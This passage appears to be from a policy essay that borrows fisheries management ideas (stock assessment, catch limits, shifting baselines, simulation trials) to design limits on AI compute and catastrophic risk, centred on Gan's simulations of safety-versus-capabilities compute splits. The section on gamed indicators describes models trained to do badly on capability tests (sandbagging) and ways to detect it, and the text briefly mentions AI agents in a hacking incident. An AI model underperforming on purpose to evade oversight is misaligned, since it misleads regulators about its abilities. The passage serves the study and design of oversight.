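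Another possibility is to infer the risk from how systems behave. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats risk as a hidden state, much as a stock assessment treats biomass. Its method predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and attributes the differences to the system's data, hardware or model. It then restricts whichever part is in danger of exceeding its risk budget. But Banerjee and Raju do not claim that behaviour alone can separate the three sources, and their guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. The starting estimates come from ratings of each part, so the ratings partly serve the purpose that catch data serve in a stock assessment.

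Near misses are the most promising data. For example, METR investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A count of such incidents could be used in an indicator, but it would also rise when investigators looked harder. Even a good count would show only whether precursors were becoming more common, not how many of them precede a catastrophe.

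### Change between updates

Fisheries managers usually update limits every one to three years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months, a fast case that matches the growth of Anthropic's computing costs from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, a company whose capabilities research is limited to a fixed percentage of its compute could quadruple that research in a year.

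The illustrative rule avoids this by fixing the total in units, but a unit becomes more productive as algorithms improve. Regulators could therefore update the limit when a model reaches an agreed capability milestone instead of on a fixed date. Gan tests splits of compute that change at such milestones. A constant split that funds extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%, and a split that changes at 11 milestones lowers it to 51.0%, with customers giving up the same value of services in both cases.

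Researchers disagree about when the limits should be strictest. Gan's best schedules put more than a third of compute into safety research at the start and taper off, because early knowledge protects against every later danger. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when the risk is higher and smarter AI systems can help with safety research. The disagreement depends on whether early safety research still works on much stronger models. Gan's baseline assumes it does, and Gan notes that the result can reverse if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough.

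### Gamed and worn-out indicators

Companies that want a higher total have reason to influence the indicators, for example by training a model to do badly on capability tests. To catch this, the AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and having AI auditors search research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

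Compute is easier to count than to classify by purpose. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for investors, in which the company says it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". According to its accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines capabilities research with safety research, internal use and free users. Anthropic's estimate that 6% of its research compute went to safety is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

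Publication could reduce the incentive to mislabel research. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, companies would publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its rivals. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on their best systems, since publication would reveal how those systems worked.

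Even an honestly reported indicator can stop working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Once models reach the top of a scale, the index stays flat however much they improve. In the illustrative rule, the speed indicator would then rise to one just when the models had become too capable for the test to measure their progress.

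The southern bluefin rule suggests a partial remedy, since two of its three inputs do not depend on logbooks. An AI rule could similarly use data from cloud providers, which can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. The providers could expose hidden training runs but could not tell safety research from capabilities research. Regulators would also have to agree on a replacement for each test before it saturated.

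### Drifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists took the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there, so a decline over several generations could look like a series of small changes.

Some AI companies' safety policies allow a similar drift. According to GovAI, these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, on the theory that total risk would barely change. GovAI disputes this because companies cannot easily judge a competitor's model, and because accidents such as harmful health advice probably increase with the number of users. It also warns that one company's lapse could lead many others to relax their safeguards at once, or that small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed, which it calls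 a "boiling frog" effect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes another trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The obvious remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used and recommends that they state their choice. Fisheries managers similarly express limits as percentages of the unfished stock, though estimates of that stock can change too, as New Zealand's did for orange roughy.

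Loss of control is simpler in this respect because the risk is zero without advanced AI, so all of it counts as an increase. The illustrative rule also does not use competitors as a baseline, because the legislature sets the tolerable total as an absolute probability. That total could still rise over time if each new legislature treated the previous total as normal and added a little.

### Testing the rule in simulation

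An AI rule would need a test like the one that whaling scientists ran on simulated whales. Ziosi and colleagues think the robust methods that Lempert and colleagues recommend for deep uncertainty are largely untested for frontier AI. Gan's study comes close to such a test.

It covers 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some versions, the research is less productive, its lessons fade as models become stronger, or it also speeds up capabilities research. In others, danger continues after the takeoff. A regulator must choose one fixed split of compute before knowing which version is true. The split must not reduce the value of the services customers receive by more than 11.5% compared with a full-speed takeoff, or delay any capability by more than 12 months.

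Gan calculated the results of 11,804 splits in all 13 versions. A split's regret in a version is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best split for that version. Gan then chose the split with the smallest maximum regret across the versions. If customers can use all the compute that becomes free after the takeoff, that split is 50% for capabilities research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers.

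| Version of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen split | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 0 |
| Benefits from the growth of compute | 59% | 35% | 0 |
| Also speeds up capabilities research | 75% | 59% | 5.4 |
| Baseline, but danger continues after the takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |

The regulator loses almost nothing by not knowing how productive safety research is, because nearly the same split of compute is best in every version where safety work does not speed up capabilities. Gan also varied the full-speed risk in the baseline from 5% to 90%. This changed the level of risk, but not whether customers or capabilities research should give up compute. The unknown scale cancels out, as it does when ICES multiplies a survey index by a harvest rate based on the same survey. People who disagree about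 the total risk might therefore still agree on how to divide compute.

They could not use the result to keep risk within a tolerable total, because the same split leaves a risk of 35% in one version and 99% in another. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan notes that each kind of rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A cap on compute fixes the activity but leaves the risk uncertain, while a ceiling on risk would leave the length of the delay uncertain.

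The whaling trials allowed for biased surveys and unreported catches, whereas Gan assumes that regulators can see every use of compute and enforce limits on it. Gan's splits also stay fixed once chosen, unlike the catch limits in the whaling trials, so the study cannot show whether following a rule would reveal a mistake in time to correct it. A fuller test would run the whaling scientists' yearly loop with a hidden level of danger in place of the whales, biased indicators in place of the surveys, and companies that conceal some of their compute.

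Researchers could build such a simulation now, but they would have little evidence about which simulated worlds are realistic. Gan fitted the danger in the model to a single worked example from the AI Futures Project and does not claim that the fit validates the model. Kirkwood and Smith's ranking of evidence for whales puts theory alone last, below data on similar species, and nothing is similar enough to advanced AI to supply such data. Companies would press testers to use optimistic worlds, as South Africa's fishing industry did. If the testers included a world in which any amount of capabilities research exceeded the tolerable total, only a limit of zero would pass.
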